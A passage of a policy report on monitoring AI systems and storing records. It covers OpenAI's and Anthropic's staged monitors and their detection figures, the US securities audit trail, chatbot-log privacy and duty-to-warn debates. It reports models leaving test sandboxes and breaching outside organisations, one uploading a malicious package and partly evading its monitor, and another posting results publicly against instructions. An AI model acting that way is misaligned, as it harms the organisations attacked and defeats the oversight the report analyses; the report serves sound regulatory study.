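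An embedded evaluator could have learned of the 27 June alert the same day. But if the contract had allowed the evaluator to raise it only in private with the staff who had already decided to continue, the test would probably have gone ahead. An evaluator who could take a warning to the company's board or to a regulator without losing the job would have had a better chance of stopping the test.

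## How developers monitor AI systems while they run

An auditor who visits once a year may learn of a failure months late, so developers also use software to watch their systems as they run. After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic extended this monitoring to far more of their own training and testing, and both published some figures on how well it works. The figures give much more information about how fast the monitors raise an alert than about how often they are wrong.

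### What one log entry contains

An agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and proposes an action, the software around it carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model. A good log has an entry for each turn of the loop. For the invented benefits agent that mistook monthly wages for weekly ones, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 March, 09:14:07 |
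| Task and step | Case 48213, step 6 |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Instruction | Stop the payment if monthly wages exceed $2,000 |
| Data received | Wages of $1,300, from the employers' database |
| Written reasoning | $1,300 a week is $5,633 a month, which is over the limit |
| Proposed action | Stop payment |
| Monitor's decision | Allow |
| Result | Payment stopped at 09:14:09 |

The entry lists the proposed action and the result separately because a monitor may block the action or the command may fail. The version number shows whether an update came before the error. The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems would leave most of these fields to the developer.

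### Why a record is not an explanation

The software around the model writes most of the entry as a record of what happened, but the model itself writes the reasoning, which makes it a different kind of evidence. In the benefits case the reasoning shows the mistake immediately, but in one of Anthropic's incidents it misled the investigators. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while uploading its malicious package to PyPI, and Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents, on 30 July, was based on such statements.

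Anthropic later tested that explanation by restarting the model from points in the middle of the run and changing the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model single results from the run, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. On 9 September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

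That correction took 41 days. If a developer must report within 72 hours why a model acted as it did, it may have little to offer except the model's own explanation. A regulator could ask for the record immediately and the explanation later. The developer would then have to keep the model version and the test environment, since the experiment needs both.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

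A monitor can check a proposed action before the AI system carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect ones) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a milder version called auto mode, which blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. After three denials in a row, the tool prompts the user to decide what to do.

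Blocking an action matters most when nobody can undo it. OpenAI told an internal model to post its results from a public machine-learning contest only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model also posted them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the technique and used it in a series of record-setting entries. The leak did little harm, but confidential data could spread in the same way.

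When a monitor blocks actions, every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that reviews a run after it ends avoids these interruptions and can draw on the whole run, but any damage may already be done.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitoring system for models that work alone for hours or days. Each step such a model takes can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so the monitor reads the whole run so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Leaving that decision to the user suits an employee whose agent has been stopped by mistake, but it is a weaker safeguard when the user is in a hurry to finish the task.

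### From cheap filters to human reviewers

Having a powerful model read everything would be very expensive, so developers monitor in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced in August. Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

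OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects the activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detects the activity, in addition to any time before detection.

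The rule for pausing may matter more than the speed of the alert. After the alert of 27 June, staff let OpenAI's test continue. Under the August rule, they would first have had to show that the alert was false. Anthropic's escape classifier relies even less on human judgement, because it ends the task without waiting for a person to review it.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Three measures describe how well a monitor separates severe events from harmless ones:

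recall = severe events flagged ÷ all severe events

false-positive rate = harmless events flagged ÷ all harmless events

precision = severe events flagged ÷ all events flagged

Suppose a public chatbot handles one billion interactions a day, and 100 of them are severe, such as real help with a chemical weapon. The first filter catches 90% of the severe interactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second stage, which uses a stronger model, keeps 95% of the true alerts and 0.1% of the false ones.

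| | Severe | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 100 | About 1 billion | |
| Flagged by the first filter | 90 | About 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Kept by the second stage | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 8% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about one alert in 11,000 is real after the first filter. Reviewing every alert by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours a day, or more than 20,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The second stage reduces the review time to 181 hours a day. About one in 13 of the remaining alerts is real, and the system has missed 14 or 15 of the 100 severe cases.

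This result assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that the second stage dismisses a harmless conversation flagged by the first as reliably as it dismisses any other harmless conversation. That is optimistic, because both stages may flag a chemistry lecture or a novel about a poisoner. If the second stage kept 2% of the false alerts instead of 0.1%, reviewers would have about 20,000 false alerts and 3,350 hours of work a day.

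The reviewers can also be wrong. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Recall is the hardest of the three measures to check, because nobody has a list of the severe cases the monitor missed. Reading a random sample doesn't help much. If about 10 severe cases remain among a billion interactions that the first filter let through, a sample of a million would most likely contain none. A developer can instead plant test cases and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures recall only for the kinds of failure the testers thought of.

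Monitoring is much easier inside a company. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, 10 of which go seriously wrong. The first filter alone would produce 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, which reviewers could read in about 18 hours. Requiring people to examine each serious alert within 30 minutes is therefore realistic for a developer's own training and testing, but it could overwhelm a company if the rule also covered a public chatbot.

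### What the developers' figures show

OpenAI's published delays in detecting and reviewing incidents are short. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach.

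OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system, so the replay shows only that the system would catch that incident. In July, the company replayed a small set of earlier cases through its whole-run monitor. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that those they missed were low severity. OpenAI gave no recall or false-positive rate in its July or August post.

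Anthropic has published more detail on errors. It tested several monitors on the records of its first three incidents, which those monitors had not covered when they happened.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% | 55% |
| Review afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | Incident caught | About 50% |

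The percentages are shares of a run's turns or actions, not the chance of catching the incident. The classifiers against hacking end a session at the first flag, so 40% is far more than enough. Auto mode denies one action and lets the agent continue, so a 7% rate might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic says its new escape classifier catches the behaviour reliably. The 1% figure for Mythos 5 shows that a capable model can sometimes mislead the software monitoring it.

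The two monitors with the best results were switched off in these tests because they flag too much. A hacking test consists of the actions they are meant to stop. Defenders have the same problem. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack using leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work and Hugging Face staff had to use a model on their own computers.

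### Runs that nobody was watching

A monitor can only catch problems in the runs it covers. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its most advanced models. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as internal use of Codex, its programming agent. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of records from the rest afterwards. It has since extended this retrospective review to most other internal use of advanced agents.

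Gaps in monitoring can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. An average of about 400,000 exchanges a day went unfiltered. Anthropic also did not record the flagged traffic or send it for review, so it would now be hard to establish what the filters would have caught.

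Anthropic's searches of its old records show the difference between coverage and recall. In the first search, published on 30 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator.

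Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude then read those. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to do the same at ten minutes per record. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe. The result is reassuring about break-ins, but it depends on one Anthropic model judging the conduct of others. The company found the false police tip only on 28 September, after publishing these results.

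### What the federal survey found missing

Independent standards would make these figures easier to judge, but such standards hardly exist yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It found broad agreement that developers and deployers should monitor AI systems after release, but few validated methods or even shared terms. Companies share little information about incidents. Experts also had not settled how often to monitor or how to divide the work between software and people.

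The report sorts monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, runs without interruption, serves its users well, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules, and benefits people at large. Most of the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have described looks for unauthorised or dangerous actions. The benefits agent's error falls under the first kind, because the agent was not working as intended, and a monitor that looks for break-ins would have missed all 1,200 wrongly stopped payments.

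Two of the report's definitions would weaken a monitoring law if a legislature copied them. "Monitoring" means any measurement, continuous or not, so a company could comply with a yearly study. "Post-deployment" begins when a system is at least partly in operation, so the law would not cover the training and test runs in which most of the 2026 incidents happened. Rao and colleagues chose these definitions to set the scope of a survey, and they did not test any monitoring method.

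### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. For a two-stage system, the extra cost is roughly:

added computing = first-stage cost + (share escalated × second-stage cost)

Each stage's computing use is measured relative to that of the work it checks. Suppose the first stage uses 2% and escalates 3% of the work, and the second stage uses six times as much computing as the work it examines, because it rereads the whole run. The total is 2% + (3% × 6), or 20%. These inputs are invented to match OpenAI's total. If the first stage escalated only 1% of the work, the total would fall to 8%, so a more precise filter saves computing as well as reviewers' time. For a chatbot whose filter escalates 0.1%, the total would be 2.6%.

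Human review may cost less than the computing used for monitoring, at least for a large company. The 181 hours of daily review in the chatbot example would require about 32 full-time staff and cost $6.6 million a year at $100 an hour. At OpenAI's rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year running the models it monitors would spend $200 million on computing for monitoring. Staffing is harder for a small developer, because keeping one person on duty day and night takes at least five employees, however few alerts arrive.

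False alarms also waste time. OpenAI made the first version of its whole-run monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A regulator that punished every missed incident and ignored false alarms would push companies towards monitors that flag so much that staff stop taking them seriously.

### What a regulator could receive

A regulator could ask for a live feed of everything the monitor reads. In the chatbot example, that would be a billion interactions a day, and the regulator would need its own filters, computers and reviewers to use them. It would also hold a huge number of private conversations. A feed limited to a developer's own test runs would be smaller and less intrusive, but few agencies have staff who could interpret it.

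**Alerts.** A regulator could receive every alert that reaches the developer's reviewers, or only those that reviewers confirm. Confirmed alerts are fewer, but even 86 a day comes to about 31,000 a year, nearly a hundred times the 320 reports that a small office could read. A regulator that received only confirmed alerts would also miss any that staff wrongly dismissed, as may have happened on 27 June. For a developer's internal runs, it would be more useful to send the regulator every highest-priority alert automatically and have the developer add its decision afterwards. The regulator could then see which alerts the developer had dismissed.

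Developers already publish some summaries voluntarily. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and introduced a framework for tracking and publishing such cases. An analyst quoted in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called this a step in the right direction but pointed out that the process remains internal and voluntary. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and says it wants to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often. Selected cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. A compulsory summary could add the share of runs monitored, the number of alerts and pauses, how long reviewing them took, and the share of planted test cases the monitor caught.

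A regulator with access on request leaves the records with the company and asks for what it needs. This works only if the company has to answer. Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking Anthropic how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed. In a follow-up letter, the office complained of the company's "unwillingness" to provide the information. A letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not compel an answer.

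METR obtained more access through a contract with Anthropic, which lets it see a wide range of records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing records for METR's investigation. A legal right of access might have a similar effect, because a company that expects an outsider to read its records has a reason to search them first.

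Automatic alerts, regular summaries and a right of access would together give a regulator most of what it needs without a live feed. The regulator could use the summaries to decide what to investigate, and its access to check them.

### Systems the developer cannot see

All of this depends on the developer being able to see what its model is doing. When a customer runs an agent, the work may pass through the developer's model, another company's software, a rented server and the customer's own database, each with a separate log. Rao and colleagues list logging across such distributed systems as an unsolved problem. In the benefits case, the developer's log might show a command to stop a payment, while only the employers' database would show that the wages had changed from weekly to monthly. If every company recorded the same number for a given task, an investigator could at least join the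 logs.

A deployer also has fewer ways to monitor a model than its developer does. OpenAI's first-stage detectors use the model's internal activity, which is available only to whoever runs the model itself. A deployer that uses the model over the internet has to judge it by its words and actions. But the deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do and can see the effects of its actions.

Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that an outside partner had built, and the company has since divided monitoring work with outside testers. It asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. They must give the monitor the limits of the exercise, and if the model exceeds them, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. These practices do not apply to ordinary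 customers, whose models have Anthropic's own safeguards. A law could divide the duty similarly, with the developer monitoring the model and the deployer checking its effects.

That division doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no logs or alerts from those copies, and the person running one can remove any monitor that came with it. Hugging Face had a good reason to use such a model when other companies' filters blocked its investigation, but an attacker could use the same model unobserved. A law could require businesses and public agencies to monitor the open-weight models they deploy, and ask companies that rent out computing power to watch for signs of abuse. Neither measure would stop someone who runs a model privately and ignores the law. The organisation under attack may then be the first to notice, as Hugging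 Face was in July.

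## Stored records: the US securities audit trail and chatbot conversations

An investigator can do little with a monitor's alert unless somebody has kept the records behind it. The simplest rule is to keep everything. US securities markets come close with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders to buy and sell shares and options. Its history shows what a nearly complete record costs and who objects to it. Chatbot companies also hold huge stores of records, but theirs contain private conversations. Publishers have demanded these conversations in court, and some officials want companies to report them to the police.

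### Why regulators wanted every order

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, partly because each market kept its own records in its own format. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, proposed a remedy within three weeks of the crash. Its *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) proposed that the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, jointly build a single system.

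Regulators could already ask brokers for trading records called "blue sheets", but these list only completed trades. Suppose a trader wants to buy shares cheaply. She places orders to sell 50,000 shares through Broker A, which makes the price seem about to fall, so other sellers lower their offers. She then buys 5,000 shares at the lower price through Broker B and cancels the sell orders. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal, but her blue sheets would show only an ordinary purchase.

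The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) includes cancelled orders. Exchanges and brokers report when each order arrived, where they sent it, and whether they changed, cancelled or executed it. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, links these events into a history of each order.

The 2010 proposal would have required most of this information in real time, at an estimated cost to the industry of about $4 billion to set up and $2.1 billion a year to run. Firms objected to the expense, and the SEC concluded that regulators could do most of their work with slightly older data. Its 2012 final rule gave firms until 8 am the next trading day to report it.

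The usable record takes longer to produce. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), which opened a review of the whole system, regulators receive raw data two days after a trade. Firms have until the third day to correct errors, and the corrected, linked record is due on the sixth. At that pace, the record of the first day of the Hugging Face break-in would have been ready about four days after the break-in ended. Such a record helps investigators explain an event but would rarely help anyone stop it.

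### Four times the estimate

In 2016, the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Much of the increase is due to trading activity. The system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, compared with about 14.6 trillion a year in the plan. At the 2024 volume, the 2025 budget works out at about $1.61 per million records, down from a planned $3.82. Quotes for options, which trading firms' computers revise constantly, rose from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

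A law requiring a central log of every action by every AI agent would carry the same risk. The number of records would depend on companies' software, even though the legislature had defined what counts as a record.

The exchanges have since reduced the CAT's budget to $156 million for 2026, largely by processing less data, moving some of it to cheaper storage and deleting more. They are now allowed to delete some options quotes after six months and everything after three years. An investigator working on a four-year-old case could still request blue sheets, but would have to ask each broker for cancelled orders.

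These budgets cover only the central database, not what brokers spend preparing their reports, and the SEC was still asking firms for that figure in 2026. Jones Day (2025) says the database cost more than $1 billion to develop, but the law firm represented the trading company Citadel Securities against the SEC.

### Who pays

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT and vote on its budget, while brokers pay for much of it without a vote. The SEC's 2023 funding plan charged a third of the cost to the exchanges and FINRA, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers, but it let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers.

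In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the plan. The National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025) gives two of the court's reasons: the exchanges could pass on all their costs while keeping control of the database, and the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the database intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes, and the exchanges kept it running on money they had already collected.

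The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. It keeps the three-way split but bars the exchanges from charging brokers a separate fee for the exchanges' own share. The exchanges can still try to recover that money through their ordinary fees, which the SEC reviews. The power to bill brokers expires in March 2028. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued again eight days after the approval (*ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*).

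The SEC is now considering paying for the database and running it directly, though probably not before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. Brokers favour this, and in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, their main trade group, SIFMA, calls for the money to come from the SEC's congressional budget. Brokers have an interest in someone else paying, but their argument is sound, because an agency that must pay for each extra field of data has a reason to ask whether it needs the field.

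### Removing the names

The original plan would have stored the name, address, date of birth and social security number of every individual who traded. Critics feared both hackers and the government, and the American Securities Association argued that collecting this data violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC removed the personal fields in stages.

| Date of SEC decision | What the CAT no longer has to collect |
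|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals; names and addresses of companies; employers' identification numbers. The exchanges may also delete details already collected |
| March 2026 | Identification numbers of large traders |

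Investigators can still follow one customer across brokers. Each broker's software converts the customer's social security number into a code, and a separate, secured system converts that code into a customer ID. A customer should get the same ID at every broker, so the spoofer's sell orders at Broker A and her purchase at Broker B appear under one ID.

But the database no longer contains her name. The investigator has to look up her account codes and ask each broker for it, which takes longer. Brokers have 10 business days to answer a blue-sheet request. The method also works less well for foreigners, who may receive several IDs if they show different identity documents to different brokers. The SEC had planned to consider retiring blue sheets once the CAT was complete, but it may now need them more than before because the CAT no longer holds names.

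This seems a good trade-off. As with the coded triage log, a thief who copied the database would not get names, and an official who wants a name has to request it from someone outside the government. The American Securities Association still objects to what it calls an "Orwellian customer ID", and officials can indeed trace the ID to a person. Removing the ID would protect customers further, but investigators would lose the link between Broker A and Broker B. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that it needs the ID to meet its own duty to police trading.

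### What the record has made possible

The SEC has used the CAT for work that did not require real-time data. In December 2022, it charged an employee of a large asset manager and an outside trader over an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of the manager's orders. It said its analysts had used the CAT to uncover the scheme. Its staff also used CAT data to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021, when the number of accounts trading the stock in a day rose from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000.

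It is much harder to say whether such results justify the cost. In its 2026 review, the SEC asks whether the CAT is necessary at all and whether a different system should replace it, which suggests that the agency may lack a convincing estimate of the benefits.

NHTSA estimates that the federal order on automated-car crashes costs companies about $2.4 million a year, roughly 1.5% of the CAT's 2026 budget. But people usually notice a crash, whereas detecting spoofing requires combining many orders that look ordinary. A nearly complete record is easiest to justify for harms of that kind, such as the benefits agency's 1,200 wrongly stopped payments, each of which looked correct on its own.

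### Court orders for private chats

An order to buy shares has a fixed set of fields, but a chatbot conversation can contain anything, including a confession or details of an illness or affair. Much of it may concern people who never used the chatbot.

OpenAI normally deletes unsaved ChatGPT conversations after 30 days. On 13 May 2025, a court ordered it to keep them (Gülen, 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*). The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The order covered even chats that users had marked for deletion (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used the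 model to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*). The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to retain those it had already saved.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers. The judge considered them relevant to the infringement claim and to OpenAI's allegation that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

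OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang refused, citing the removal of identifying details and a protective order that limits who may see the material, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026)). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of the model's output (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

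These orders matter for safety rules because they show that a court can override a company's promise to delete records. Logs that a legislature requires for safety investigations, such as the six-month logs in the EU's AI Act, could also become evidence in unrelated lawsuits. To prevent this, the legislature has to restrict other uses of the logs in the same law that requires them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

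In June 2025, an automated review at OpenAI flagged messages about gun violence from the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, in British Columbia. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it and banned the account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about an "imminent" threat. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, five of them students at the secondary school, and wounded 25 before killing herself.

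OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It discovered her second account, which its systems for keeping out banned users had missed, only after the police had named her, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

Live monitoring had worked in this case, giving OpenAI a warning eight months before the attack. OpenAI removed the user from the account it was watching but didn't tell anyone who could visit her. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had told them. They had previously been to her home over concerns about her mental health and had once seized guns there, which they later returned, so they might have taken the warning more seriously than OpenAI did.

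Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to tell the police but did not require it to. Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains that companies "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm. The federal minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened legislation. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and stronger procedures for reporting an "imminent and credible risk". It thus kept the requirement that a risk be imminent, which had ruled out a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

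By September, OpenAI had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, while the Canadian AI Safety Institute was examining its practices. Solomon's office said it was too early to call these steps sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. The province's attorney general also asked for changes to the Criminal Code after a magazine reported that the chatbot had coached the shooter.

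The federal government's main response is Bill C-34, which it introduced in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Such a protocol could range from showing the user a helpline number to calling the police. British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. A parliamentary committee was still studying it on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

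### Whether companies should have to warn the police

The argument for a duty to warn is that the company may be the only one that knows of a threat. US law has applied similar reasoning to therapists since 1976, when California's supreme court held in Tarasoff that they must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. A legal standard would also replace the thresholds that each company sets for itself. British Columbia's premier has said that OpenAI will join the province in pressing for a national standard.

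The first difficulty is false accusation. Monitors for rare events produce mostly false alerts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users would send the police the names of about 1,000 innocent people. Some would be novelists, and some would be people in distress for whom a visit from armed officers is dangerous. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), says automated reporting of child pornography has already ensnared parents who photographed their child in the bath. Human review before each report would reduce such errors, but reviewers would still have to distinguish fantasy from intent using only the text.

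People may also stop saying what they think, including those who most need help. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20%, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. The economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that homicides rose by about 5% in US states that imposed a mandatory duty to warn on therapists, perhaps because patients hid their intentions or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and it concerns therapists rather than chatbots, but it is direct evidence against the claim that a duty to warn saves lives.

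The third objection is that the state could use the records for other purposes. The law professor Michael Geist told BetaKit that he saw no significant difference between requiring reports on chatbot conversations and having Google monitor emails and report on them. Canada is considering a separate bill that would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, and would make it easier for the police to obtain, in some cases without a warrant. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that more than 20 civil society groups oppose the bill and that the Senate proposed amendments in late November.

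The government replies that every other G7 country has such a law and that the police need it to deal with crimes such as extortion. It also maintains that Bill C-34 is constitutional, though it accepts that the bill might affect freedom of expression and privacy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says*).

These objections are strongest against a duty to report every disturbing conversation, and weaker if the duty covers only cases where a trained reviewer finds a credible plan to kill or seriously injure people. Such a duty should not require the attack to be imminent, because planning can take months. Regulators would still have to decide whether companies must look for such plans. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. The same rule for threats would limit surveillance,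 but a company could avoid the duty by not looking.

### What each privacy measure gives up

**Short retention.** A company that deletes chats after 30 days has less for thieves, litigants or the police to take. But Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days, and OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Under a 30-day limit, both records would probably have been gone by then. A company can keep flagged records for longer, which would have preserved Van Rootselaar's messages, but it would still lose the records of cases its monitor missed.

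**Removing identifiers.** The CAT's method works fairly well for records with fixed fields. In a chat, identifying details may be in the text itself, as when someone pastes in a CV or describes a rare disease in a small town. Deleting those details can also remove what an investigator needs, such as the name of the intended target. If the company permanently erases a user's identity, nobody can warn the police about that user, so a safety system needs a way to recover identities.

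**Aggregate analysis.** In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that lets its staff study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Clio is suited to detecting harms that many users share. It could show, for example, that conversations about self-harm had doubled in a month. It is poorly suited to finding one person planning a shooting, because it would discard a group that small. Anthropic's safety staff can trace some groups back to accounts, but those users then lose the privacy that aggregation gave them.

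**Access after a trigger.** The company could keep the records and let outsiders see them only after a defined event, such as a death, a court order or a high-priority alert. This would stop officials from browsing the records, but also from noticing a pattern across several companies before a trigger occurs. The choice of trigger matters because if it had been a death, investigators would have seen Van Rootselaar's messages only after the attack.

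A flagged conversation could be the trigger instead, with the user's name withheld, as names are in the CAT. An independent reviewer would read the flagged messages without knowing who wrote them, and the company would give the police a name only if the reviewer found a credible threat. The police would then never learn of most people whom the monitor wrongly flagged. But the reviewer would have to decide without knowing whether officers had already been to the user's home.

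## How monitored firms game the measurements: trucks, air quality and AI

Audits, logs and incident reports rely on measurements that the monitored company can influence. Nobody has yet measured how much AI developers distort these measurements. In older monitoring systems, economists have found distortion by comparing official figures with data the monitored party did not control, such as crash records or satellite images.

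### Truck drivers who kept to their hours and drove faster

US law limits how long truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017, the Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which is much harder to manipulate. The department had estimated that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

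*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the devices made the roads safer, using data from about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Eight of these companies served as the control group. Changes in the weather or the economy should affect large and small companies alike, so a change among small companies alone is probably due to the mandate.

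After the federal government mandated monitoring devices in trucks, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the working-hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Crashes among small companies did not fall relative to those among large companies, and may have risen.

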